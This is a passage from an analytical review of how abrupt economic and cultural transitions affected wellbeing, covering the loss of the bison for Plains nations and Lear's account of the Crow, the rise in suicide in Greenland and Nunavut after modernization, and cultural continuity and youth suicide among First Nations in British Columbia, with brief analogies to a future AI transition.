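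The gap was almost as large, also about 19 points, among men born after 1871, who were children when the herds disappeared and had never made a living from them. This suggests that the lack of new work mattered more than hunters' attachment to their old work. The census is a crude guide to what these men did, though. It recorded paid jobs and farming, so a man who led ceremonies or settled disputes might well have counted as having no occupation.

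Between 1945 and 2019, income per person on the reservations of bison nations was about 25 percent lower than on those of the comparison nations, with no sign of catching up. Differences in farmland, the Dust Bowl, self-government and the division of reservations into private plots explain little of this gap. Adjusting for differences in colonial history, such as when railways came and when nations gave up land, shrinks the gap by about a third and makes it less certain.

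### Whether it mattered that the loss was sudden

The best comparison for studying abrupt transitions would be between nations that lost the herds in a decade and nations that lost them over a century. The published article instead compares nations that lost the bison quickly with nations that never depended on them, so its results can't separate the effect of the speed of the loss from the effect of the loss itself.

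The 2019 version does make the comparison, measuring how much of each nation's land lost its bison between 1730 and 1870 and between 1870 and 1889. The table shows its results beside those of the published article.

| Outcome | Sudden loss compared with gradual loss (2019 version) | Sudden loss compared with no reliance on bison (published article) |
|---|---|---|
| Height of people born after 1886 | Fell 4.5 to 9.4 cm further (men only) | Fell 1.8 to 2.9 cm further |
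| Share of a mother's children who survived | 5 to 8 points lower | 10 to 16 points lower |
| Income per person | About $1,550 to $2,680 lower in 2000 | About 25 percent lower, 1945–2019 |

In Feir and colleagues' summary, nations that lost the bison gradually had about 20 percent less income than nations that had not relied on bison, while nations that lost them suddenly had about 40 percent less. On its face, this is strong evidence that speed does harm.

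There are several reasons to doubt that sudden loss did more harm than gradual loss. Among former bison nations, the income difference between those with sudden and gradual losses is statistically significant only in the simplest calculation, and not after the economists adjust for colonial history. The height estimates are also suspiciously large. According to the 2019 version, nations with a gradual loss lost height too. If nations with a sudden loss had fallen another 5 to 9 cm behind the gradual-loss nations, they should have fallen at least that far behind nations that never relied on bison, but the published estimate is under 3 cm. The economists also warn that the size of the height result depends on how they classify branches of the Sioux and Ojibwe.

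The most serious problem is that the nations that lost the bison slowly differed from the others in more than speed. The herds that shrank slowly included those in the eastern woodlands, where bison were scarcer and people often hunted deer and hare as well, so these nations had less to lose as well as more time to adjust. I would be surprised if speed made no difference, since a people with a century to adjust can learn other work before it has to, but this evidence is too weak to show how much it mattered.

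### Why recovery was so slow

People usually adjust to the loss of an industry by moving or taking up other work. Both were hard for the bison nations. Until well into the twentieth century, Native Americans generally needed an official's permission to leave a reservation. Ranching would have suited many former hunters, but it required money to start, and officials resisted it. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency in charge of reservations, supported little except farming.

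In the published article, Feir and colleagues argue that a shortage of credit kept these nations poor. Between 1900 and 1930, the gap in the share of men working in any industry narrowed from 30 percentage points to 10. Most of the men went into farming, which the Bureau financed. But the gap widened from about 3 points to 11 in manufacturing, mining and construction, where the American economy was growing and which needed private capital. Among men with jobs, those whose nations were further from a bank in 1870 were more likely to be in farming by 1930 and less likely to be in the other three industries. Distance from a bank made no clear difference to whether men had work at all.

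The effect seems to have persisted. Among bison nations, each doubling of the distance to a bank in 1870 goes with roughly 10 percent less income in recent decades, beyond the small difference that distance makes elsewhere. The economists compare places equally far from a large city, so remoteness alone doesn't explain the pattern. But the result is only marginally significant, and it loses significance when they account for how densely settled each area was in 1870. Banks may also have opened where people already expected business to do well. Credit probably helped, but the evidence doesn't prove that a lack of it blocked recovery.

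The 2019 version gives a different explanation, stressing the limits on movement and the restriction to crop farming. It finds that nations with earlier farming experience recovered as much as 90 percent of the long-run income loss. Their children suffered about as much at first as those in other bison nations, so experience seems to have helped with recovery but not with the initial shock. This could be consistent with the later argument that bison nations got stuck in farming, since knowing how to farm was valuable when the government would support no other work, but farming became a poor living as the rest of the economy moved away from it.

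In 2019, Feir and colleagues also proposed that the loss had caused a lasting psychological injury, passed down through families and communities. Using death records from 1988, they found more suicides on the reservations of nations that had lost the bison suddenly than on those of nations that had lost them gradually. County records showed a difference in the same direction but were inconclusive. They called this evidence only suggestive and left it out of the published article.

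That decision seems right, because the records cover a single year, a century after the event, and the comparison does not adjust for the reservations' own incomes. A hundred years of poverty and confinement could have raised suicide rates without any inherited trauma. Greenland, where suicide rose after a modernization without war or famine, is a better place to look for a psychological effect.

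### Plenty Coups and the end of counting coups

To describe what the loss was like for the people who lived through it, both the economists and Lear turn to Plenty Coups, a Crow chief who lived in what is now Montana and Wyoming. In 1927 he told his life story to Frank Linderman, a white writer. He said that the Crow lost heart once the buffalo had disappeared, and that their spirits never recovered. "After this nothing happened," he added, and he would not talk about the years on the reservation.

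Lear asks what the words would mean if they were literally true, although the obvious reading is that the speaker was describing depression. His answer depends on what the Crow counted as an achievement. A warrior could plant a decorated coup-stick in the ground during a battle, which committed him to hold that line or die. Other feats, or coups, included striking an enemy with the stick and taking a tethered horse from an enemy camp. The philosopher Charles Taylor explains in his review for The New York Review of Books that a people who follow the herds have no fixed borders, so they need their rivals to recognize their claim to the animals wherever they are, and counting coups forced rivals to do so.

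Lear argues, roughly, that pushing a stick into the ground counts as planting a coup-stick only because of the practice around it, which includes rival tribes, warfare and hunting grounds worth defending. On the reservation, there was no more hunting and the government had banned war between tribes. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but in Lear's view this would no longer be a brave act, or even a failed attempt at one. Likewise, taking a horse from another tribe had become a matter for the local police, as The Point notes.

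Lear illustrates the difference with a customer who orders a buffalo burger at a restaurant and learns that the last buffalo is dead. The customer has tried to order and failed. If restaurants no longer existed and nobody knew what ordering was, he could not even try. Lear thinks the Crow were in the second position. Nothing happened after the buffalo went away because nothing anyone did could any longer succeed or fail by the standards that had given their lives a point.

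The loss affected many people besides warriors. Children were named after a famous man's exploits, women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and the Sun Dance, a major religious ceremony, was a prayer for revenge. A father could not pass on skills that no longer had a use. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

Charles Taylor doubts that most people in modern societies could lose so much at once. If professional football disappeared, a champion player would suffer badly but could still be a husband, a churchgoer or a businessman, and succeed in those roles by standards unrelated to football. The Crow had few such alternatives. An act that has become impossible also differs from one that others can do better. A mathematician outperformed by an AI system can still try to prove a theorem, and people still know what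 it would mean to succeed.

### Radical hope

Lear's other question is how anyone could face such a loss well. As a boy, Plenty Coups went into the wilderness to seek a vision, as was the custom, and dreamed of a great storm that the Chickadee survived. According to The Christian Century, the Chickadee survived because it listened and learned from others' successes and failures. The elders took the dream to mean that the buffalo would disappear and white people would take over the country, but that the Crow might keep their land if they learned to listen as the Chickadee did.

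Lear calls the attitude this made possible "radical hope," which he defines as hope for "a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand what it is." An ordinary hope has a definite object, such as a good harvest. The Crow's ideas of a good life came from hunting and war, so they could not say what a good life would be without them. They could only hope that there would be one, and that they would recognize it as theirs.

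Lear argues that this was more than wishful thinking because it led Plenty Coups to look at the situation clearly and act on it. Plenty Coups allied the Crow with the United States against rival tribes, and said they did so because it was the only way to save their country, not out of love for the white man. He took up farming, urged young people to go to university, and led delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep control of large territories. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought such cooperation dishonourable. Lear considers Plenty Coups's course a legitimate form of courage, but does not claim that Sitting Bull was wrong.

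Charles Taylor finds this largely convincing but wonders whether people can sustain such hope without faith in something, such as God, history or their own resilience. The Crow did believe that God protected them. The outcome also gives only limited support to radical hope as a strategy, since it concerns one people and one leader, and other nations may have hoped just as much and still lost their land.

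### How much the Crow case can support

Lear relies heavily on four words from Plenty Coups, who was about eighty at the time and, as David Toole points out, spoke through a translator. Linderman put the remark in a note at the end of his book. According to The Christian Century's review of *Radical Hope*, Plenty Coups went on to tell Linderman, "You know that part of my life as well as I do." He may therefore have meant something much simpler, that he saw no need to describe years Linderman had witnessed himself. Pretty Shield's remark gives Lear some independent support, although it also reached us through Linderman.

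Lear can answer that he is describing a possibility, which would be worth understanding even if Plenty Coups meant something else. Webb notes that Lear says throughout that he is less concerned with what happened to the Crow than with how anyone should face such a collapse. That is a fair defence of the philosophy, but it means the book is not evidence of how such a loss affects people's health.

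Another objection is that much happened to the Crow after the buffalo went away. Plenty Coups married, farmed and testified before Congress. A history that stops at the reservation leaves out how people raised families, argued over policy and made new customs, which is what a reader interested in adaptation most needs to know. Lear seems to have taken this objection seriously. Museum of Dreams' *The Chickadee Dream* reports that in a 2015 lecture in Sydney he spoke of a responsibility to rethink the significance of Plenty Coups's life. For him, this included learning from the Crow themselves about their culture before and after the loss of the buffalo.

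In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objects that Lear wavers between saying that the Crow way of life became impossible and saying that it became unintelligible. Plenty Coups could no longer count coups, but he talked freely to Linderman about the old life and evidently understood it well. If so, he still had his ideals but had lost the chance to live by them, and perhaps the ability to apply them to his new situation.

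Lear may also tie Crow culture too closely to war and hunting. His own account of radical hope depends on parts of the culture that outlasted both. Plenty Coups found his guidance in a dream, in the customary way, and the elders used their traditional authority to interpret it. The Chickadee already had a place in Crow belief. The Crow also kept some of their land and had leaders who could bargain for it. If everything else in Crow culture had depended on counting coups, Plenty Coups would have had nothing to draw on when it ended.

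## Greenland's modernization and the rise in suicide

Greenland may be the historical case closest to a benign transition. From about 1950, Denmark spent heavily to give Greenlanders modern houses, hospitals and schools, and they became healthier and richer without a war or a famine. But suicide, which had been very rare, rose in the 1970s and 1980s to one of the highest rates in the world, and it has only partly fallen since.

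Doctors recorded a single suicide in Greenland in the 1950s, when the reforms began. Surprisingly, the steep rise came about twenty years later, mostly among people too young to remember the old way of life.

### What Denmark set out to do

Denmark had ruled Greenland as a colony since 1721. In 1950 about 22,500 Greenlanders, nearly all of them Inuit, lived in small settlements along the coast. They hunted seals and, after the sea warmed early in the century, increasingly fished for cod. Many lived in crowded houses of stone and turf. Danish journalists who visited in 1946 described poverty, illness and an outdated economy, and blamed the colonial administration for neglect.

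In 1950 a Danish commission known as G-50 proposed building a modern fishing industry and gradually concentrating the population in towns with ice-free harbours, where services would cost less to provide. The Danish parliament turned the plan into law within two months. In 1953 a new constitution made Greenland part of Denmark, with two seats in parliament. A second committee, G-60, kept the same aims but called for investing 2.1 billion kroner between 1966 and 1975, compared with the roughly 300 million the government had invested between 1948 and 1958. Even allowing for inflation, the heaviest investment came well after the reform began.

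Housing changed on the same timetable. Builders had put up 2,950 new houses by 1963, but apartment blocks became dominant only later in the decade, according to *Afkolonisering, boliger og kvindeforeninger i Grønland ca. 1945-1970*, a history of Greenlandic housing. The largest block, in the capital, Nuuk, held about 1 percent of Greenland's population. Its doorways were too narrow for people in thick winter clothes, and tenants had to keep their fishing gear on the balconies.

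People in Greenland moved quickly from villages to towns. *Time trend by region of suicides and suicidal thoughts among Greenland Inuit* (Bjerregaard and Larsen, 2015) puts the share living in villages at 68 percent in 1951, while their later review, *Three lifestyle-related issues of major significance for public health among the Inuit* (2018), gives 50 percent for 1950. The starting point is therefore uncertain, but by 2017 only 13 percent lived in villages.

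### What improved

Tuberculosis had caused about a third of all deaths. The authorities opened a sanatorium in Nuuk, sent a ship along the coast to find new cases, and vaccinated children. New cases fell from 23 per 1,000 inhabitants in 1955 to 2.9 in 1965, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Housing conditions and tuberculosis*. Deaths from all causes fell from 24 per 1,000 people in 1951 to 8 in 1960. Iversen (1971) notes in *Epidemiological basis of tuberculosis eradication* that hardly any other place has recorded such a decline.

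Infant mortality fell from 150 per 1,000 births in 1950 to 68 in 1960, and Statistics Greenland recently estimated it at about 10. Life expectancy rose from 63 years in 1977–81 to 71 in 2011–15, according to Bjerregaard and Larsen, but it is still well below Denmark's.

The reforms clearly saved many more lives than suicide later took. Between 1951 and 1960, the yearly death rate fell by 16 per 1,000 people, partly because the population became younger. The suicide rate peaked at 1.2 per 1,000 a year. The lives saved count against the view that Denmark should have left Greenland alone.

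### Who decided, and who got the jobs

Greenland's elected provincial council approved the guidelines for the G-50 reforms in 1949, and in 1952 it voted to support joining Denmark. Greenlanders had no vote in the Danish referendum on the new constitution. When the council complained about development in 1959, it wanted more influence and faster progress. So Greenlandic leaders mostly chose modernization, but they had little control over how it happened.

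Danish officials planned the work, and Danish workers did most of the building, because training Greenlanders first would have taken too long. The number of Danes living in Greenland rose from about a thousand in 1950 to 7,000 in 1970. By 1962 these temporary workers together earned about four-fifths as much as the entire Greenlandic population. Greenlanders' share of leading positions fell from 49 percent in 1930 to 25 percent in 1958, and their share of skilled jobs fell from 92 to 28 percent. Some of this decline reflects the many new posts that Danes filled. Still, a young Greenlander in 1960 would have seen that leaders and skilled workers were usually Danish.

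Danes also earned more for the same public work. Greenlandic politicians had understood equality with Denmark to include equal pay, but after G-60 reported, people born in Greenland still earned less on the official pay scale. The interpreter Guldborg Chemnitz, who had grown up in Greenland and studied in Denmark, wrote in 1964 that she had tried to be both a Greenlander and a Dane. She took the decision to keep pay unequal as a sign that Danes would never fully accept her.

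Some of the programme was coercive. Officials ruled out moving people by force to concentrate the population, but they refused public money to settlements they expected to close. Frederik Lynge, a Greenlandic politician, objected in 1952 that this could drive people out of places where they wanted to stay. Many others moved by choice, faster than the towns could house them. But the inhabitants of three villages near the American air base at Thule had to move more than 100 kilometres in winter, according to Smoke Tree Manor's *Greenland 2*, a short online history.

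In 1951 the authorities sent 22 Greenlandic children to Denmark to turn them into a Danish-speaking elite. Most later returned to Greenland, where they lived in an orphanage rather than with their families. Between 1961 and 1980, another scheme sent about 10,000 schoolchildren to Denmark for up to a year. Most participants later said it had helped their Danish and their careers. From 1966, doctors fitted contraceptive coils in about 4,500 women and girls, roughly half of those of childbearing age. Many had not consented, and some did not know they had been given a coil. Denmark apologized for the coil campaign in 2025.

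These abuses make Greenland an imperfect model of a benign transition, since some of the harm came from what officials did rather than from the pace of change. On the other hand, the Inuit kept more of their earlier society than the Crow or the other bison nations did. They remained a large majority in their own country and gained home rule in 1979, and virtually all of them still speak Greenlandic.

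### The suicide record

Between 1901 and 1930, the authorities recorded ten suicides among Greenland Inuit, or 2.4 per 100,000 people a year. Bjerregaard and Larsen's series shows one recorded suicide between 1951 and 1959, 23 in the next five years and 33 in the five years after that. A national register of causes of death has existed since 1968. The rates below come from *Time trends and geographical patterns in suicide among Greenland Inuit*, which covers people born and living in Greenland.

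| Period | Suicides per 100,000 people a year | Adjusted to a fixed age structure |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 28.7 | 33.3 |
| 1975–79 | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| 1980–84 | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| 1985–89 | 120.5 | 99.7 |
| 1990–94 | 101.6 | 96.9 |
| 1995–99 | 102.4 | 106.1 |
| 2000–04 | 94.7 | 101.9 |
| 2005–09 | 83.7 | 84.6 |
| 2010–14 | 88.2 | 86.7 |
| 2015–18 | 81.3 | 80.4 |

Adjusted for age, Greenland's suicide rate stayed at around 100 from 1985 to 2004, with no lasting improvement until about 2005. Most accounts instead say that suicide peaked in the late 1980s and then declined. The adjustment removes the effect of high births in the 1950s and 1960s, which meant that an unusually large share of Greenlanders in the 1980s were in their late teens and twenties, when suicide is most common.

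Landslægeembedet, the office of Greenland's chief medical officer, recorded 50 suicides in 2025, or 88 per 100,000, the highest rate since at least 2018. This rate covers everyone in Greenland, including Danes, so it isn't directly comparable with the table. If all 50 people were Inuit, the Inuit rate would be about 98. The overall rate was between 69 and 83 in the previous seven years, and with only 50 deaths, the rise in 2025 could easily be chance.

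### Young men, and the places that changed last

From 1970 to 2018, men aged 20 to 24 had the highest suicide rate, at 387 per 100,000 a year. In 2025, 84 percent of those who died by suicide were men. Women's rates have risen slowly since the 1980s while men's have fallen, and the researchers who found this have no clear explanation.

Suicide risk depends more on when a person was born than on the calendar year, a pattern known as a cohort effect. Youth suicide began to increase among people born in the 1950s and more than quadrupled among those born in the 1960s. Among people born from 1950 to 1989, suicides tended to occur at younger ages in each successive group, but rates after age 30 were similar. Young people born in the 1990s have had somewhat lower rates. People born in the 1960s were in their late teens and twenties in the late 1980s, so the peak at that time is what one would expect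 if something went wrong for them as children.

The rise also reached different regions at different times. In Nuuk, the suicide rate passed 150 per 100,000 in the early 1980s and fell to about 60 after 2000. Rates in other west coast towns levelled off in the late 1980s, while those in the western villages started low and slowly caught up with the towns. In East Greenland, the poorest and most remote area, the rate reached about 300 in the late 1990s and was still three times the national rate in 2015–18. About 3,100 people live in East Greenland, so a rate of 300 per 100,000 means about nine deaths a year.

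Modernization reached these places in roughly the same order. It started in Nuuk, while the G-50 commission thought the east and far north were ready for little more than better schools and health care. Bjerregaard and Larsen suggest that Nuuk's suicide rate rose early because modernization started early there, and later fell because living conditions improved. They think the remote regions started late and never got the same improvement, but acknowledge that their data don't test this directly. Migration could also explain part of the gap, if people with better prospects left for the capital.

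### Nunavut

Inuit in Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic, went through a similar change somewhat later. From the 1950s, the Canadian government moved families from hunting camps into settlements and sent children away to school. Police files from 1920 to 1945 record only 25 Inuit suicides in all of the Northwest Territories, which then included Nunavut. The rate in Nunavut was about 10 per 100,000 in the early 1970s and later rose above 110, according to Jack Hicks, whose research Varga describes in *High Inuit suicide rates rooted in historical trauma*. *Transforming Communities* (Kral, 2009) reports a rate of 122.5 for 1999–2003, ten times the national rate.

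Hicks compared suicide in three Arctic regions. It began to rise in the 1960s in northern Alaska, about ten years later in Greenland and in the 1980s in Nunavut, each time in the first generation born in towns. He used the fall in tuberculosis deaths to date the arrival of active government, since treating the disease was one of the first services governments provided. Those deaths fell first in Alaska, then in Greenland, then in Canada, the same order in which suicide began to rise. Hicks told CTV News that a link between modernization and suicide was "the only logical explanation."

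That is too strong, because three regions would line up in the same order by chance one time in six. Still, the Canadian and Alaskan cases make it much harder to blame something peculiar to Danish policy. They also suggest that modernization alone does not determine how high the suicide rate rises. *Suicide amongst the Inuit of Nunavut* reports that rates in Canada's four Inuit regions ranged from 60 to 275 per 100,000 in 2009–13. Rates vary even more among First Nations communities in British Columbia.

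### Why did it happen?

Better recording can explain only a little of the rise in suicide. The jump from no recorded suicides in 1955–59 to 23 in 1960–64 looks suspicious, and some earlier suicides may have been recorded as accidents. But the register's counts have agreed well with police counts since it began. Over one recent seven-year period, for example, the police recorded 330 suicides and the register 328. Bjerregaard and Larsen also checked deaths with no diagnosis or an uncertain cause, and did not find the concentration of young men that hidden suicides would produce. Better recording also would not have made young people's suicide rates quadruple from one birth cohort to the next.

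The loss of hunting is the most popular explanation, but it only partly fits the evidence. *Beyond geopolitics* (2026), an editorial in The Lancet Regional Health – Europe, connects the rise with a shift away from hunting and fishing that redefined people's roles within a generation. This fits the fact that most of the dead were men, but not their ages, because the men who gave up hunting were adults in the 1950s and 1960s, when suicide was still fairly rare. It also fits the regional pattern poorly, because the highest rates later occurred in the main districts of the east and far north, which the G-60 committee had still classed as hunting country.

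A better version of this explanation focuses on the roles young men could not get. *Beyond Epidemiology*, Hegelund's master's thesis on men's suicides in Greenland, summarizes earlier research that described young men as caught between traditional and modern ways of life. Hunting no longer brought much money or official respect, but the new careers required good Danish and an education that was hard to get outside the larger towns. Among the bison nations, too, men who had been children when the herds disappeared were about as likely to lack an occupation as older men. In both places, the shortage of good new roles may have mattered more than grief for the old ones.

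Discrimination probably made that shortage worse. A survey in the early 1960s found that ordinary Greenlanders felt ignored and disadvantaged, and the pay rules gave them good reason to. But the share of Danes in the population peaked at 19 percent in 1975, and Greenland got home rule in 1979, just before suicide rose fastest. If discrimination or outside control had been the immediate cause, suicide should have eased at least somewhat in the 1980s. Either could still have done lasting damage earlier, to children who grew up seeing Danes in charge. The death register has no information on discrimination, so it can't be used to settle the question.

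Childhood adversity is the explanation that best fits the timing of the rise in suicide. Until the 1950s, most Greenlanders could not legally buy alcohol and brewed their own beer. The authorities lifted the last restrictions at the end of 1954. Alcohol imports rose from 6 litres of pure alcohol per adult in 1960 to 22 litres in 1987, then fell below 9. Bjerregaard and Larsen report that in health surveys, as many as 65 percent of people born between 1965 and 1995 said there were alcohol problems in their childhood home, compared with under 40 percent of those born before 1945. Children in such homes were also more likely to suffer violence and sexual abuse. Adults who had often experienced alcohol problems at home, or sexual abuse, had up to four times the odds of recent suicidal thoughts.

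This explanation has gaps. The surveys rely on adults' memories and exclude those who died. In 2014, people in Nuuk were the most likely to report frequent alcohol problems in their childhood homes (33 percent, compared with 18 percent in villages), but Nuuk's suicide rate was comparatively low by then. Many Greenlanders born before 1945 also grew up with heavy drinking, but very few of them died by suicide when young. Alcohol at home probably did the most harm when young people also had poor prospects.

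It may also be how modernization did its damage, so the two explanations are compatible. Kral found that Inuit in Nunavut themselves thought the trouble lay in the family. They said that settlements and schools had separated the generations, and that extended families could no longer live together in the tiny new houses. In two communities, 68 percent of suicides between 1980 and 1998 followed a problem in a romantic relationship. Breakups happen everywhere, but Kral argues that they became so dangerous there because young people had lost many of the family ties that once helped them through.

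Suicide can also spread from one person to another. In *Suicide loss of a close family member in childhood and suicide later in life*, Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues (2026) tested this within families by following 25,663 people born in Greenland between 1983 and 2012. Those who had lost their mother to suicide before the age of ten were 3.4 times as likely to die by suicide. The figure was 2.4 for those who had lost a sibling to suicide and 1.9 for those who had lost their father. Those who had lost their mother to other causes were 2.5 times as likely to die by suicide, so much of the effect of a mother's suicide may come from growing up without her.

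Transmission within families cannot explain the epidemic, because at most 27 of the 482 people in the study who died by suicide had lost a parent or sibling to suicide before the age of ten. Among people in the study whose parents were both alive, the suicide rate was still 115 per 100,000, roughly ten times Denmark's overall rate. Spread between friends could be more important. About 60 percent of adults have lost a friend or relative to suicide, but registers don't record friendships, so nobody has been able to test this in the same way. Bjerregaard and Larsen suggest that young people may have come to see suicide as a more acceptable response to problems. That might explain why the rate stayed high after drinking declined, but it could not have started the rise, since there was hardly any suicide to imitate at that point.

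The most plausible account combines several of these explanations. Rapid change disrupted many families while alcohol was cheap and legal, the first children to grow up in those conditions then faced poor prospects, and the suicides that followed put others at risk. Modernization does not have to raise suicide rates, which fell in China as the country modernized.

### Why the harm came late

The usual figure of twenty years somewhat overstates the delay between modernization and the rise in suicide. Recorded suicides were already increasing in the early 1960s, and the heaviest investment came after 1965, so the children most affected may have been born during the most intense phase rather than after it. Still, the first visible rise came at least ten years after the reforms began, and the peak came about thirty-five years after they began.

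Durkheim's theory doesn't predict this, because he expected suicide to rise while people were adjusting their expectations, which should have affected the adults of the 1950s. Those adults formed new expectations, especially of equal pay, and were disappointed, but few died by suicide. They had grown up under the old norms and could perhaps still rely on them. Their children grew up while the old norms were losing authority and before new ones had formed, so anomie may describe the children's situation better than their parents'.

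The delay made the harm very hard to detect in time, even though the Danish government was looking for it. After newspapers reported heavy drinking and violence, the Ministry of Greenland set up a committee for social research in 1955. Its report on alcohol was fairly reassuring. Consumption of imported spirits rose by 57 percent between 1954 and 1959, but total consumption fell by 8 percent because people were brewing much less beer at home. These figures may well have been right, but they covered the first five years, and the large increase came afterwards. The committee seems to have stopped meeting after 1964, before the suicide rate began its steepest climb.

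An official in 1960 who looked at mortality, income, housing and suicide would have concluded that the reforms were a great success. The committee's survey of attitudes a few years later was a better warning, because it found that ordinary Greenlanders felt ignored and disadvantaged.

Anyone monitoring an AI transition could make the same mistake. Ten years of good outcomes among adults would be little evidence of how children still at home would fare. Following several birth cohorts from early childhood into their twenties would be more useful, as would measuring things that change sooner than suicide does, such as parents' drinking, neglect, and whether teenagers expect to find a place in adult life. Researchers would also have to find the people who don't answer surveys. In Bjerregaard and Larsen's model of a cohort born between 1960 and 1974, people who had reported suicidal thoughts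 in a 1993–94 survey accounted for only 14 percent of later suicides, while people who had not taken part accounted for about two-thirds.

### What prevention has achieved

Greenland launched a national prevention strategy in 2005. The suicide rate was 94.8 per 100,000 in the five years before and 91.5 in the seven years from 2005, a difference that chance could easily explain. Bjerregaard and Larsen caution that this does not prove the strategy useless, since it might take decades to improve the conditions in which children grow up. There is also no comparison group to show whether the rate would have been higher without the strategy.

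The current strategy, Qamani, runs from 2023 to 2028. Courthouse News reported that it offers courses for ordinary citizens and local contact points where professionals and volunteers can work together. Greenland's government, Naalakkersuisut, said in *Besvarelse af §37 spørgsmål nr. 101-2025 vedrørende forebyggelse af selvmord* (2025), a written answer to a member of parliament, that police statistics for 2023 and 2024 showed no fall in suicides or attempts. Officials were still exploring how to set up the planned local teams, and had evaluated none. Contacts from under-18s with the national counselling service, Tusaannga, did rise from 375 in 2023 to 618 in 2024, after it opened a website for them. The increase shows that the service reached young people, but not that it prevented deaths.

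Many of those at risk never contact a clinic. Landslægeembedet found that none of the 50 people who died by suicide in 2025 had approached the health service about suicidal thoughts in their last week. Twelve had attempted suicide before, and only four of those had accepted the health service's follow-up programme. The office concludes that treating individuals will not be enough and recommends limits on the price, sale and marketing of alcohol. It notes that alcohol was present in all 10 cases with information on it, but the other 40 had no such information, and doctors may be more likely to mention alcohol when they find it.

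Hegelund criticizes Qamani for concentrating on psychology and medicine and neglecting poverty, colonial history and men's roles. That may be fair, but there is little research on what would work better. *A systematic review on risk and protective factors for suicide and suicidal behaviour* (Seidler, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) found 15 usable studies, all of which examined what raises the risk. Only three mentioned anything that lowers it.

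Nunavut's experience is similar. Its government adopted a suicide prevention strategy in 2011, but the territory's worst year was 2013, when 45 Inuit died by suicide. Kral describes a more hopeful episode in Igloolik, one of two communities where young people organized their own programmes, with local support, and suicides stopped for a time. Chance could be part of the reason. At Nunavut's average rate, a town of 1,500 people would have about two suicides a year, and would have none in roughly one year in six.

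The largest sustained fall in suicide in Greenland was in Nuuk, where the rate dropped by more than half between the 1980s and the 2000s. Most of this decline came before Greenland had a national suicide prevention strategy. Nuuk had the country's widest choice of jobs, its university and its main hospital, and much of what Greenlanders had been promised from modernization was available there.

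## First Nations in British Columbia: why suicide rates differ between communities

Suicide rates differ even more between First Nations communities in British Columbia than between regions of Greenland. First Nations are the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and the Métis. The province has nearly 200 officially recognized First Nations communities, called bands. Between 1987 and 1992, some bands had extremely high suicide rates among people aged 15 to 24, while more than half had no youth suicides. The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde argued that the communities with few suicides had done more to preserve their culture and regain control of their own institutions. Their work is probably the best-known evidence that self-government protects people after a disruptive change.

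The change was neither benign nor especially abrupt. Canadian governments criminalized Indigenous religions, forbade Indigenous languages, and sent children to residential schools over several generations. In the 1960s, welfare agencies placed many children with non-Indigenous families or in institutions. The communities chose none of this, and most ended up poor. Parents and elders lost much of their role in raising and teaching the young. We can therefore learn little from this case about how the speed of change affects wellbeing, but it is useful because all these communities lived under the same federal and provincial governments and later differed in how much control they had over their own affairs.

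### The theory of self-continuity

Before turning to death records, Chandler, Lalonde and their colleagues asked young people how they could still be the same person after changing so much. Younger children pointed to something that stays fixed, such as a name or fingerprints. Older teenagers usually described a personality that lay beneath the changes, or explained how their past had made them who they were. All of the more than 200 ordinary young people they interviewed could give some answer.

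The researchers then interviewed adolescents in a psychiatric hospital. Patients who were not suicidal could answer, though their answers were typical of younger children. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada’s First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) reports that 84 percent of the roughly 50 suicidal adolescents tested by then tried to answer but could not.

They argue that many people have suicidal thoughts at some point, but few act on them, because they care about the person they will become. Someone who can't see that future person as themselves loses this reason to hold back. Adolescents are especially at risk because they may outgrow one way of understanding their own continuity before they have found another. A culture can support them during this period by giving them responsibilities that come from the past and a future they expect to share. If the culture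 has been broken up, young people lose that support when they most need it.

The interviews fit this theory, but a suicidal crisis could also make it hard to think about one's future. The failure to answer would then be a symptom rather than a cause. The step from individuals to communities is more speculative. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledged that they did not yet know how something like a land claim could affect a particular adolescent.

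### The markers of cultural continuity

No government agency measures cultural continuity, so Chandler and Lalonde chose six features they could check for in each of 196 bands, and compared youth suicide rates in communities with and without each one.

| Marker | What counted | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year, with the marker | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | A legal right to a large measure of economic and political independence | 18.2 | 121.0 |
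| Land claims | Early steps to secure title to traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Education | Most students attended a school run by the band | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Health services | Some direct control, such as funding for permanent health workers | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Cultural facilities | At least one building set aside for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Police and fire services | Substantial local control | 99.0 | 123.7 |

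For comparison, the rate was 108.4 among all First Nations youth in the province and 24.0 among all young people there. Communities with none of the six markers had a rate of 137.5, and communities with all six had no youth suicides. Chandler and Lalonde showed the rates in between only in a chart, but they found a clear downward trend as the number of markers rose (p < 0.002).

Chandler and Lalonde later extended the work to 1993–2000 in a book chapter, *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada’s First Nations*, and added two markers. One was whether women held most of the seats on the band council, which they thought important because the west coast First Nations were historically matrilineal. The other was local control of child and family services, which Aboriginal leaders had urged them to include. All eight markers were associated with lower suicide rates, and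 communities with all eight had no suicides. More than half of the bands again had no youth suicides, and the same communities generally did well or badly in both periods. Adult suicide, which the first study had not covered, was also concentrated in some communities and absent from others.

### How much of the difference is chance?

Suicide rates in very small communities can be misleading. Suppose 100 communities of about 300 people each have 50 people aged 15 to 24, all with the same suicide risk of 100 per 100,000 a year. Over six years, each community can expect 0.3 youth suicides (50 × 6 × 0.001). By chance, about 74 communities will have none. Another 22 will have one, a rate of 333 per 100,000 a year, and the remaining 4 will have two or more, a rate of at least 667. A researcher who saw only these rates might conclude that some communities had found a way to prevent suicide, even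 though the risk was the same in all of them.

The real communities were not much larger. They had 17,902 young people, or about 91 each, and 97 youth suicides. The highest rate for any band was 3,636 per 100,000, which is what two deaths among eleven young people over five years would produce. If 97 deaths were spread at random over 196 communities of equal size, about 119 communities would have none, and the actual number was 111. So the most striking finding, that more than half of the communities had no youth suicides, is roughly what one would expect if the risk had been the same everywhere. The review *Global incidence of suicide among Indigenous peoples* found a related pattern worldwide, with the widest gaps between Indigenous and other populations in studies of small populations.

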